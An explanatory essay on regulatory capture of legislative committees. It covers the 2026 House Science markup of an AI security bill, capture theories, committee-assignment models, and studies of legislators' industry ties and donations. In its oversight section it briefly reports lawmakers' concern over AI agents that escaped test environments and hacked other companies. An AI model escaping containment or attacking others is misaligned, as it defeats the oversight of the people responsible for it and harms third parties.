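# Do Specialized Legislative Committees Get Captured by the Industries They Oversee?

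## What does a legislative committee do, and what counts as capture?

A legislative committee is a small group of legislators who do part of a legislature's work. Each committee has a jurisdiction, meaning the subjects, laws and agencies it may handle. Its members hear witnesses, rewrite bills and question officials, and they and their staff usually come to know the subject better than their colleagues do. Critics have long worried that a company that wants something from the US Congress can concentrate on a few dozen known members instead of all 535. They fear this will lead to capture, a lasting shift of a committee's decisions away from the public interest and toward an industry's, caused by that industry. The same worry applies to the proposals for a dedicated AI committee that appeared in Congress in late 2026.

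### A bill in the House Science Committee

Most bills in Congress go first to a standing committee, a permanent committee with a fixed subject area and the power to write and approve legislation. A recent example is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on June 18, 2026. Its four cosponsors include Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that the Biden administration had called the AI Safety Institute.

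The Speaker's office first refers each bill to the committee whose jurisdiction covers it, so how a bill is drafted affects where it goes. H.R. 9363 went to the Science Committee, which handles the Commerce Department's standards agency. Obernolte was also working on a broader draft that combined the center in H.R. 9363 with limits on state AI laws and rules for the most capable models. That draft would almost certainly fall partly under other committees' jurisdiction.

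The next step is usually a public hearing, where witnesses with different views on the measure testify, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *In Committee*. The committee then holds a markup, a session in which members propose and vote on changes to the text. The Science Committee marked up H.R. 9363 on June 25, a week after its introduction. According to the record House Science Committee Republicans published, members first accepted a replacement text from Obernolte and then considered seven amendments to it. Three passed by voice vote: one on standards for AI agents, one on research into explaining how AI models work, and one telling the center to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. Sponsors withdrew the other four.

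Two of the withdrawn amendments were Obernolte's. They would have raised the center's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and lifted a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he called $20 million "insufficient" but conceded that nobody yet knew the right amount. Babin said he also favored a higher figure but wanted nothing in the bill that might slow it down later.

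The committee then voted 29–0 to send the bill on. Formally, a committee recommends amendments to the House rather than passing a bill itself. It ends the markup by voting on a motion to report the bill, for which a majority of its members must be present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House* (2022). The bill is then "ordered reported", and it counts as reported once the committee files its written report, which the chair must do promptly (Schneider 2005, *House Committee Markup*). After that the bill waits for the House leadership to give it floor time, so a committee is much better placed to stop a bill than to get one enacted. By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

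The parties fill the seats on these committees. In the House, each party has a steering committee, strongly influenced by party leaders, that matches members to seats. The party's full membership ratifies the list, and the chamber then approves it, almost always as a formality. Members ask for the seats they want, so a committee's membership partly reflects who cared enough to ask. The majority party takes the chair and, on nearly every committee, most of the seats.

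The chair decides which bills get a hearing or a markup, chooses most of the witnesses and hires most of the staff, and so can settle a question before any vote. At the same June markup, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to offer an amendment to a different bill, on how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She told the committee that the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered it, though she did not know whether the threat came from Babin or from staff, and she held it back. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would take up every idea. The office of Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, made the same complaint about several amendments. These complaints come from one side of a partisan dispute, but chairs ordinarily have the power they describe.

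### An oversight inquiry

Committees also check how agencies and companies behave, through hearings, document demands, reports and budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes the purpose as ensuring that laws work as intended and agencies administer them efficiently. Most inquiries begin with a request. If that fails, a standing committee can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. House and Senate rules give every standing committee this power, according to Congressional Research Service testimony.

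A 2023 dispute shows how a committee can use a subpoena to get information from an agency. On March 28, Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, subpoenaed a 2021 "dissent cable" in which 23 State Department officials objected to policy on Afghanistan. The department raised concerns about sharing the document, and the committee threatened to hold the secretary of state in contempt of Congress. After the two sides negotiated the conditions of access, committee members reviewed the cable, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

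Testimony works similarly. Committees can compel a deposition, which staff lawyers may conduct, but many witnesses instead agree to a voluntary "transcribed interview", according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), a law firm's guide. If a witness refuses outright, the committee can only recommend contempt to the full chamber. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-469* (2026) recommends holding former Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in contempt for refusing a House Oversight Committee subpoena.

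Members without the chair's backing have much less power. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats, then in the minority, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI got 23 questions and two weeks to answer them. The signatories also wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker could arrange (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). A company can ignore such a letter and face only some bad press.

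### Standing, select and joint committees

The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) sorts congressional committees into three main types.

| Type | Power over bills | Number in the 2025–26 Congress | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Considers, amends and recommends bills; oversees agencies | 20 in the House, 16 in the Senate | House Science, Space, and Technology |
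| Select or special | Depends on the resolution that created it; many only investigate | 2 in the House, 4 in the Senate | House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party |
| Joint (members from both chambers) | None today; studies and housekeeping | 4 | Joint Economic Committee |

A committee's label is not a fully reliable guide to its powers. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence works much like a standing committee, and in 2011 Congress gave a temporary joint committee on the deficit the power to consider legislative proposals. What an industry can gain from a committee depends on the committee's actual powers. A committee that can only hold hearings can embarrass or flatter a company, but it cannot write an exemption into law.

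Other legislatures divide the work differently. In the UK House of Commons, a temporary public bill committee goes through a particular bill line by line. Select committees are usually permanent, and backbenchers across the House elect most of their chairs. These committees monitor government departments, take evidence and publish reports, but do not amend bills. So the members who know an industry best seldom decide the wording of legislation as a group. The European Parliament is more like the US Congress in that its standing committees amend legislation, with one member, the rapporteur, steering each proposal through. But the European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, so a committee there mostly revises drafts written by others.

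### From Stigler to a stricter test

The modern idea of capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the 1971 article that made it famous. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as something that firms demand and politicians supply. The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can do, and an industry can use those powers in four ways: to get cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hinder substitutes for its product, and fix prices.

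Industries usually gained more from keeping out competitors than from cash. By Stigler's figures, US oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, far more than a cash subsidy the industry would have valued equally. He reasoned that refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer, while the quotas protected existing firms. Parties supply this protection because they need "votes and resources", and industries can offer both. The public loses more in total than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to learn of the loss or act on it.

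Stigler tested this on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from railroads. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed mainly on short ones), and where roads were good enough to bear the load. All three patterns appeared, and together they accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results, as he acknowledged. Over half the coefficients were not statistically significant.

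State legislatures, not agencies, wrote most of those rules, so his theory applied to lawmakers from the beginning. The problem is that he argued a law's true purpose should be inferred from its effects, so if an industry gained, the law was meant to benefit it. The economist Roger Noll objected that almost any policy makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find some. A ProMarket essay published half a century after the article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives the line about acquired regulation as the main example.

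Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out to fix this. They define capture as a process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone claiming capture then has to do three things:

- State what the public interest was, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
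- Show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry.
- Show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss argue that an industry's motive to influence a regulator, or its benefit from the regulator's decisions, does not prove capture. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested man expected it. By Stigler's account, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938. Carpenter and Moss rank it as probably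 the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, yet even there they find proof of the industry's causal role "elusive".

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They add a type that Stigler's article largely leaves out, corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced. Because there are few federal rules on AI, corrosive capture there would mostly mean keeping new ones from being adopted.

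Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may cause them to miss real cases of capture, but they judge false alarms to be the more common error. Their definition is also harder to apply to committees, because committee members are elected. They think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to meet the definition than deregulation by an agency, since voters can punish it. They also don't choose between two measures of the public interest: what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, and what a cost-benefit analysis supports. For a committee, the views of the whole chamber are a convenient proxy for the first measure, but the chamber can be wrong or under the same influence. Anyone assessing whether a particular committee is captured should therefore state which measure they are using.

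### Three things that look like capture

A committee can favor an industry for reasons that have little to do with anything the industry did, most often because its members represent voters who work in that industry and want it defended. Stigler found that states with many farm trucks allowed heavier loads, and a farm-state legislator would have reason to vote that way even without a truck lobby. Stigler would have counted this as part of his theory, since votes are one of the two things an industry can offer politicians in exchange for favorable regulation. On the stricter test, it is capture only if the industry's own efforts moved the decision. A committee packed with such members may still serve the country badly, but the remedy would be to change who gets the seats.

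Some members simply agree with the industry. A legislator who has opposed price controls for twenty years and votes against one after taking a donation has probably not changed position. Views that predate the seat, the money and the meetings cannot have been caused by them. But lobbyists often give free research and drafting to legislators who already share their aims, which political scientists call a legislative subsidy, and a ready-made bill may let a sincere ally achieve something they otherwise could not. If that harms the public, the third condition can hold even though nobody changed their mind. Carpenter and Moss apply the same rule to what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, where officials absorb an industry's way of seeing things. They count it as capture if firms deliberately worked to produce it for their own benefit at the public's expense.

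Access is the chance to be heard, and it may change nothing. Saxena's September 2026 article carried a photograph of a panel at an industry summit with Obernolte, another member of Congress and Chris Lehane of OpenAI. The photograph shows that a company with a large stake in AI law can get a conversation with the sponsor of H.R. 9363. It is much harder to find out whether the bill would have read differently without such conversations.

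### What evidence would settle it

The failed attempt to raise CAISI's budget is a useful test of these conditions. A suspicious reader could say that AI companies gain from an underfunded evaluator and that the committee left CAISI underfunded. On the first condition, one could argue that the center needs $100 million to do its job, and Obernolte's own amendment supports that. The second is doubtful because Congress had appropriated at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, the bill doubled that ceiling, and the chairman promised to revisit the number. There is no evidence for the third, since neither Roll Call's account nor the committee's record of the markup mentions a company asking for the lower figure. On this evidence, the chairman was being cautious to protect the bill.

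Comparisons would give stronger evidence. If members' votes move toward an industry after they join its committee, while the votes of similar members who did not join stay the same, the seat probably affects how members vote. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences, and it can also be applied to campaign money or job offers. Showing capture still requires a link between the change and something the industry did, and a reason to think the public lost by it. Documents can supply the link, for instance when a lobbyist's draft reappears in a bill against the advice of disinterested experts. The pattern also has to repeat, because every industry wins sometimes.

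Evidence against capture would include committee members voting like comparable colleagues off the committee, members holding positions that were fixed before the industry showed any interest, or a committee that keeps imposing costs the industry fought hard to avoid. The claim that "the industry" got its way is also weaker if its firms disagree about a rule, though one faction may have got its way.

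A finding of no effect on votes is limited evidence against capture. Votes are the easiest thing to count, but much of a committee's power lies in what never reaches a vote. Rivas's amendment has no roll call because she never offered it, and a bill that a chair declines to mark up leaves even less of a record. Corrosive capture would show up in what committees leave undone, so studies that look only at votes can miss it. Part of the evidence therefore has to come from the history of particular committees, including the hearings they did not hold and the bills they let die.

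## Do specialist committees attract members who favor the industry?

A committee full of members who already favored an industry when they joined may vote much as a captured one would, even if the industry did nothing to put them there. So it matters how members get onto these committees. Political scientists have three main accounts, which differ over whether the members themselves, the whole chamber or the party makes the choice.

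### Three accounts of who gets the seats

The distributive theory comes mainly from Kenneth Shepsle, Barry Weingast and William Marshall, who developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. A member of Congress from a wheat-growing district cares a great deal about farm subsidies and very little about shipyards, while a member from a port has the opposite concerns. The two could trade votes, but whoever got their bill passed first might then back out. In 1988 Weingast and Marshall argued that committees solve this problem. Each member gives up influence over most subjects in return for extra influence over the one that matters most at home. A committee can hold back bills that would undo its members' gains, so members don't have to rely on each other's promises.

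On this account, members choose their own seats, so many committees should be preference outliers, meaning their members' views differ markedly from those of the whole chamber. An agriculture committee would want more farm spending than the House as a whole, and taxpayers everywhere would cover the cost.

The informational theory instead starts from the fact that legislators often don't know what a policy will do. In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) asked why the House protects its committees so much. From the 1880s it adopted "special orders" by simple majority, and some of these barred all amendments to a committee's bill. The Constitution lets each chamber write its own rules, so a majority could have refused these limits. Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that the majority accepts them because it gets expertise in return. A chamber that limits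 itself to gain expertise would want committee members with views close to its own, because it could trust what they reported. The theory therefore predicts that outliers should be uncommon.

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins set out the partisan theory in their 1993 book *Legislative Leviathan*. Legislators win or lose elections partly on their party's reputation, so the majority party has reason to control the committees that shape that reputation. Cox and McCubbins therefore expect each party's members on a committee to resemble the party as a whole, at least when the committee's decisions affect every district. When the decisions affect only a few districts, leaders can let members choose their own committees.

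The three accounts imply different things about capture. If members pick their own seats, an industry that employs many people in certain districts gets a sympathetic committee without doing anything. If the chamber insists on members it can trust, sympathetic committees should be rare. If party leaders decide, an industry gains more from cultivating the majority party than the committee, and the committee's leanings should change when the majority does.

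Members, party leaders and the chamber all help fill committee seats, so supporters of each theory can point to a step in the procedure, and the procedure doesn't settle the question. Thakur (2025) observes in *A matching theory perspective on legislative organization* that scholars have studied who sits on which committee more than how parties allocate the seats. The theories also overlap. According to *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection*, a committee's partisanship is part of what draws members to it, which helps explain why there are committees that hand out no local benefits. Brill (2001) argues in a doctoral dissertation that many of the disagreements disappear once researchers account for the type of policy a committee handles. That seems plausible, since members have a stronger reason to fight for a seat that controls crop payments than for one that controls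 accounting standards.

### How much a biased committee can teach the chamber

The people who know most about an industry have often worked in it, represent it or like it. A legislature that wants expert committees therefore has to accept some bias and decide how much it can accept before the expertise stops being useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) presents a general model of advice from an informed person whose goals differ slightly from the decision-maker's. Gilligan and Krehbiel adapted the model to committees, using farm policy as their example.

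Suppose farmers' income from the market will rise next year by some amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chamber wants to cut farm subsidies by the same amount, so that farmers end up where they started. The agriculture committee has studied the subject and knows the true figure. It wants farmers to end up better off by an amount *b*, its bias, and the chamber knows this. The committee reports to the chamber, which then sets the cut.

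Without any advice, the chamber would cut subsidies by 0.5, the middle of the range. Its average squared error, a measure that gives large mistakes extra weight, would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If the committee reported the exact figure and the chamber believed it, the error would fall to zero. But a committee with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.5 when the true figure is 0.6, to get the smaller cut it wants. If the chamber added 0.1 to every report to correct for this, the committee would understate the figure by 0.2 instead, so the chamber can't believe any exact report.

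A rough report can be credible. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the adviser always divides the range into blocks and in effect reveals only which block the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there are two blocks, from 0 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 1. The chamber cuts subsidies by the midpoint of the reported block, which is 0.35 if the committee reports "low" and 0.85 if it reports "high".

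The committee has no reason to lie about which block the true figure falls in. If the figure is 0.9, truthfully reporting "high" leaves farmers better off by 0.05, slightly less than the committee would like. Falsely reporting "low" would leave them better off by 0.55, far more than a mildly biased committee wants. At exactly 0.7, the two reports leave the committee equally dissatisfied, so the boundary falls there.

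The blocks are unequal, and a chamber learns most from a committee that favors its industry when the committee reports something the industry would rather not hear. An agriculture committee would like the chamber to believe that market income will hardly rise and that cuts should therefore be small. The chamber discounts such a report heavily and learns only that the figure is below 0.7. A report that income will rise sharply goes against the committee's wishes, and it narrows the range to a width of 0.3.

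As the bias grows, the self-serving block expands. With two blocks, the boundary sits at 0.5 + 2*b*, so it reaches 0.9 at a bias of 0.2 and 1 at a bias of 0.25, where the "low" report covers everything. The committee would then prefer the small cut whatever it had found, so the chamber learns nothing from the committee's request for one.

The number of blocks, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)*b* is less than 1. The uncertainty left after the committee's advice is 1/(12N²) + *b*²(N²−1)/3. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the blocks were all the same size, and the second is the uncertainty added because their sizes differ.

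| Committee's bias (*b*) | Blocks (N) | Uncertainty left | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | none |

These biases are fractions of the range of possible outcomes. A committee with a bias of 0.1 prefers an outcome that differs from the chamber's preferred one by a tenth of that range. The chamber can therefore accept a more biased committee on a subject it barely understands, and the same committee becomes less useful as the chamber learns more.

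In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, policy doesn't tilt toward the committee on average when the chamber can amend freely, because the chamber knows about the committee's bias and corrects for it. This is less alarming than the capture story, but the bias still leaves the chamber less informed, and in some cases the committee doesn't study the subject at all. Studying takes time and staff, and the committee considers only its own gain when deciding whether to do it. In the model, a committee with a bias of 0.2 gains only a third as much from becoming expert as one with a bias of 0.05.

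Under a ban on amendments, the chamber must take the committee's bill or keep the existing law. This gives the committee more influence over the result and so more reason to study the issue, and its bill reveals more of what it found. The committee may also get a policy closer to its own wishes. Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that a majority would accept this under a wide range of conditions, as long as the committee's views are not extremely different from its own and expertise is not too hard to acquire. So a chamber that defers to a committee leaning toward an industry may have made a reasonable bargain.

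Whether committee members share the same bias also matters. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna 2001) reworks the theory for committees whose members lean in different directions. With such a committee, the chamber can get all the information while keeping its freedom to amend, whereas a complete ban on amendments always loses some. When members all lean the same way, every rule loses some information, but the ban loses less. A chamber that wants to keep its right to amend therefore has good reason to appoint an industry's critics as well as its supporters.

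These models have some laboratory support. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) describes an experiment in which two participants acted as committee members and advised a third party acting as the legislature. Their advice improved its decisions even though they were biased, but more extreme biases made the advice less informative. When biases were milder, the ban on amendments mostly lost its advantage. Laboratory volunteers have no voters or donors, so the experiment tests the models' reasoning but provides little evidence about how biased real committees are.

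Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to capture. First, in the version with free amendments, the committee has to report a bill. Real committees can decline to report one, and a committee that wants fewer rules than the chamber does can often get its way by doing so. Second, the model assumes that the chamber knows the committee's bias. A farm-district member's leanings are obvious, but colleagues may not know about a member's investments or hopes of a later job, and then they can't discount the bias these create.

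### Testing whether committees are outliers

In the model, outliers harm a chamber, but the model doesn't show how common they are. Finding out requires a measure of each legislator's views, and most researchers have used interest-group ratings, which score members by how often they voted the group's way. Krehbiel (1990), in *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, used such ratings for four Congresses, from 1979 to 1986, to test whether standing committees were more extreme than the whole legislature and whether their members were more alike. With few exceptions, he could not show that they were. This seriously challenged the distributive theory, because scholars had long described committees as groups of members who all wanted more of whatever the committee provided.

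Krehbiel's tests could miss moderately biased committees because committees are small. The average rating of 40 House members chosen at random would differ somewhat from the chamber's, and the tests identify a committee as an outlier only if it differs by more than chance would easily explain. A committee that is not identified as an outlier is therefore not necessarily typical of the House.

Richard Hall and Bernard Grofman raised a deeper objection in a reply published the same year. They argued that theory gives reason to expect bias only on some committees and some subjects, and that ratings based on floor votes are a poor way to find it. A liberal and a conservative who both represent dairy farmers would sit at opposite ends of most rating scales and average out to roughly the middle of the House, yet both would vote to protect milk prices. Floor votes also cover only the questions that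 reach the floor, usually after the committee has shaped them.

Groseclose (1994), in *The Committee Outlier Debate*, reviewed the dispute and found isolated cases of outlying committees but little sign of a systematic pattern. The main exception was Weingast and Marshall's 1988 article, which reported many strongly outlying committees. Groseclose re-examined that evidence and traced much of its strength to the article's methods.

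Better measurement partly reversed Krehbiel's results. Snyder and Londregan (1995), in *Comparing Committee and Floor Preferences*, allowed for error in ratings as a measure of what members want, and found outlier committees more often than Krehbiel had. In 2008, with findings still in conflict, *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* tested how much of the disagreement came from researchers' own choices. It applied several of the competing methods to ratings specific to each committee's subject, over a longer period than earlier studies.

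In 1997, E. Scott Adler and John Lapinski looked at what each House district stood to gain from a committee's work, for example because it had many farmers or a military base. They found that many committees drew their members from districts with unusually large stakes. This evidence doesn't depend on how anyone voted, and it supports the distributive theory more strongly than the ratings do. But it doesn't show how those members got their seats. Researchers who compared House members' committee requests with census data on their districts found only mixed support for the idea that members ask for seats that suit their voters.

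Some committees appear to be outliers, but most are not obviously so. The clearest cases are committees that give benefits to particular places, such as those that deal with farms or military bases. An industry that has customers everywhere but employs people in only a few districts fits this pattern less well. Its local workforce would give only a handful of members a reason to seek a seat on the committee, and the industry would need some other way to win over the rest.

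Most of this evidence comes from the US House, as *Outlying committees in the statehouse* pointed out in arguing for testing the theories in state legislatures. The European Parliament is a useful comparison because its committees also do most of the legislative work. In *The Rationale behind Committee Assignment in the European Parliament*, Yordanova (2009) compared the three theories, asking whether assignments served special interests outside the Parliament, the information needs of the full chamber or the parties. She later concluded that the committees mostly advance party politics rather than particular interests, and she credited the Parliament's formal and informal rules for this. She considered this good for democracy because voters can at least choose between parties.

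### Members' own careers and finances

A legislator can be close to an industry through their occupation, even if their district doesn't depend on it. Insurers noticed this before scholars did. The Insurance Information Institute, which represents large insurance companies, was the first to compile recurring national figures on the occupations of US state legislators. Hansen, Carnes and Gray (2018), in *What Happens When Insurers Make the Insurance Laws?*, presume that the institute hoped legislators from the insurance industry would be especially favorable to insurers. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that those legislators favored the industry.

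Legislators who have worked in an industry tend to end up on the committees that oversee it. The effect of occupation is hard to isolate, because a farming district may both elect farmers and want its member on the agriculture committee. *How Politicians' Occupational Backgrounds Structure Politics* (Landry, 2020) therefore compares legislators who held the same seat at different times, using data on almost 20,000 state legislators over two decades. The comparison also controls for changes that affected everyone from one party in one chamber in a given year, such as losing the majority. For every occupation Landry could pair with a committee, including insurance, farming, medicine and finance, members from that line of work were significantly more likely to sit on the matching committee.

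Landry then dropped the adjustment for districts, and the results hardly changed. If voters' needs had been driving the pattern, the link between occupation and seat should have looked much stronger without the adjustment. He takes this as support for the distributive theory, with the major change that members choose seats that suit their own interests and not necessarily their constituents'. A farmer who represents a suburb may join the agriculture committee and push for tax breaks on farmland that few of his voters would use, which is harder to defend as representation than seeking benefits for his district.

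Legislators often keep a financial stake in the industry they used to work in. Landry matched occupations with financial disclosures from 2015 and found that, for most occupations, members with that background were more than 40 percentage points likelier than others to receive income from the related industry. The overlap may be larger, because states set their own disclosure rules, and Idaho, Michigan and Vermont required no disclosure. Some states also let legislators leave out certain kinds of income, so the figures are a poor measure of shareholdings in particular. Members can sell their shares, and a rule limiting shareholdings can require it, but a retired insurance agent who sells every share will still have spent thirty years seeing claims disputes from the company's side.

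Landry found that these members received more money from companies and political action committees in their old industry than other members from the same district did, even when they did not sit on the related committee. He interprets the donations as support for existing allies, since people who know an industry well are hard to persuade with donations. He acknowledges that this is indirect evidence of what members think. Hamm, Hedlund and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the Representativeness of State Legislative Committees*, looked for "financial outliers", committee members who raise more from relevant interests than the rest of the chamber. In five states they found a clear link between committee seats and contributions, although its strength varied considerably by state, chamber and subject.

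Legislators who once worked in an industry don't necessarily use their position to help it. A nurse on a health committee, for example, might want to regulate hospitals more strictly than anyone else there. Hansen and colleagues studied this question in the 30 states where they could get reliable records of legislators' occupations. They counted both the bills that former insurers introduced and the bills that were never introduced.

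The researchers first compared how much insurance legislation each state took up in 2007, 2009 and 2011. Legislatures with more members who had worked in insurance considered less of it. In the simplest model, a legislature where 5% of members had worked in insurance took up about 270 fewer insurance bills and amendments than one with no such members; the average was 516. After adjusting for the year and the total number of bills, the gap shrank to 118 and was no longer statistically significant. In the fullest model it was 472. The association was negative in every model they tried, but the estimates vary so widely that its size is very uncertain. States with many former insurance workers in the legislature may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

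If the association is causal, it is the kind of influence that roll-call studies miss. Of the bills the researchers later classified, 57% were unfavorable to insurers, so insurers gain when the legislature takes up fewer bills about their industry.

Legislators with a background in insurance made up about 2.6% of the average legislature in 2011–12 but were involved in 13% of the 3,706 insurance bills, as sponsors, cosponsors or members of a sponsoring committee. That comparison exaggerates their role somewhat, because a bill with many sponsors is more likely to include one of them. They were primary sponsors of 6.3% of the bills, still more than twice their share of seats. But 87% of insurance bills came from legislators with no background in the industry, and Hansen and colleagues say that worries about industry capture of insurance regulation are "probably overstated".

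To find out which bills favored the industry, a research assistant read 500 of them and judged how each would affect insurance companies' profits. Lower limits on insurers' liability counted as favorable, for example, and a requirement to cover a particular medical procedure counted as unfavorable. The researchers used these judgments to train a program that classified the rest. Of the bills backed by members who had worked in insurance, 48.8% favored the industry, compared with 41.7% of other members' bills, though about half of the former insurers' bills went against the industry.

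Even that modest gap is uncertain. It fell to about three points and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for the primary sponsor's party, district and personal characteristics. The sponsor's party was a clearer predictor than occupation, with Republicans more likely to introduce bills that helped insurers. Hansen and colleagues warn that the adjustment may hide part of the real effect if people who work in insurance tend to be Republicans because of their views on regulation. The classification of bills was also rough. Two people reading the same bills agreed only 70% of the time, and the program matched human judgment in 73% of test cases. Random errors like these would tend to make a real difference look smaller.

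Landry tested whether electing more insurers made a state more profitable for the industry. Annual profit figures by state were not available, so he used six measures that should move with profits or with a friendly regulatory climate, including premium tax rates, average premiums and the number of insurance companies operating in the state. He found no strong evidence that it did. Average premiums and assessments rose in some versions of the analysis, while the other four measures showed no significant change.

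He offers two explanations. The test may be too weak, because it reduces each state to one observation a year and new laws take an unknown time to affect profits. Or legislators who used to work in insurance may try to help the industry, but colleagues who know their background stop them. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model would predict the second, as long as those colleagues can amend the bill.

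## Does industry money follow committee seats, and does it buy anything?

Industries give more money to the legislators who oversee them, but this alone doesn't show that the committee seat attracts the money, because some of it goes to people the industry already liked. In Landry's study, legislators who had been insurance agents or farmers raised extra money from their old industries even when they sat on unrelated committees. To isolate the effect of the seat, researchers check whether legislators' donations change when they join a committee, become its chair or lose their place on it.

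Most of this research counts donations from companies and industry groups. In federal races, companies give through a political action committee (PAC), a fund that can typically donate only a few thousand dollars to each candidate per election cycle. In state races, some states ban corporate donations, others cap them, and some allow unlimited amounts.

### When a legislator joins a committee

Representative George Whitesides, a first-term California Democrat, joined the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee in 2025. According to OpenSecrets, space industry PACs gave his campaign $10,500 in the first three months of that year, after giving him nothing in 2024. The industry already had reason to know him, since he had been NASA's chief of staff. But he had also just gone from challenger to sitting member, and interest groups favor incumbents whatever their committee. His case therefore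 can't show how much of the money was due to his committee seat.

Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. They matched legislators' committee assignments in all 99 US state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014 with campaign finance records, producing more than 440,000 candidate-committee pairings. They sorted donors into ten sectors and linked each sector to committees by searching for parts of words in committee names. For example, a committee with "bank" or "finan" in its name counted as overseeing banks.

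They then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in donations to legislators who joined the committee with the change for those who didn't. This controls for anything about a legislator that stays the same, such as a career in insurance before entering politics.

In a March 2016 draft, which used a smaller set of 317,690 pairings, Fouirnaies and Hall found that committee members received nearly four times as much from donors in the relevant sector as other legislators did. Much of that gap existed before they joined, but joining raised the sector's donations by roughly 25 to 30 percent. Donations to the two groups had moved in parallel in the years before members joined, which supports the comparison.

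The average hides large differences between industries. The percentages below are rough conversions of the draft's logarithmic estimates.

| Sector | Change in the sector's donations when a legislator joins its committee |
|---|---|
| Insurance | +150% |
| Agriculture | +65% |
| Banking | +60% |
| Health | +40% |
| Transportation | +30% |
| Energy | +15% |
| Education, construction, general business, defense | no clear change |

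States regulate insurance, so insurers have a lot to gain from knowing the members of a state insurance committee. Defense companies depend on Washington and barely react to state committees. California journalists call the committees that handle the bills most important to wealthy interests "juice" committees, and the usual list includes insurance, health and banking but not defense or education. Donors from unrelated sectors hardly changed their giving when a legislator joined a committee. They would have given more too if donors were just rewarding a legislator for becoming more prominent.

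Seats on the budget committees, Appropriations and Ways and Means, brought no clear increase in total donations from interest groups. A seat on the Rules committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the floor, raised them by about 25 to 35 percent. So donors seem to value control over which bills advance, even when the committee doesn't oversee any particular industry.

Donations are an imperfect guide to who has power, however. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, point out that a member with little formal power can be very valuable to a group if they can persuade the people who have it. A backbencher close to the chair may attract money for that reason.

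### Chairs and the leaders who assign seats

An industry that cares who sits on a committee also has reason to cultivate the person who assigns the seats. In most state chambers this is the speaker, the senate president or another leader. According to the 2016 draft, legislators' donations from interest groups more than doubled when they took over such a post. These posts come with many other powers, but after adjusting for those, the researchers found that the power to assign seats still raised donations by about 50 percent. Because that increase applies to money from all interest groups, not just one sector, it is worth far more in dollars than an ordinary committee seat.

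Fouirnaies and Hall tested whether the power to assign committee seats brings leaders more donations by looking at leaders who kept their post while their state gave them that power or took it away. Donations rose when leaders gained the power and fell when they lost it, but there were only 17 such cases and the regression estimate was not statistically significant. In states with term limits, donors stopped giving extra to the leaders who assign seats but still gave extra to committee members. A plausible reason is that it takes years of goodwill before influence over appointments pays off, and term limits don't leave enough time.

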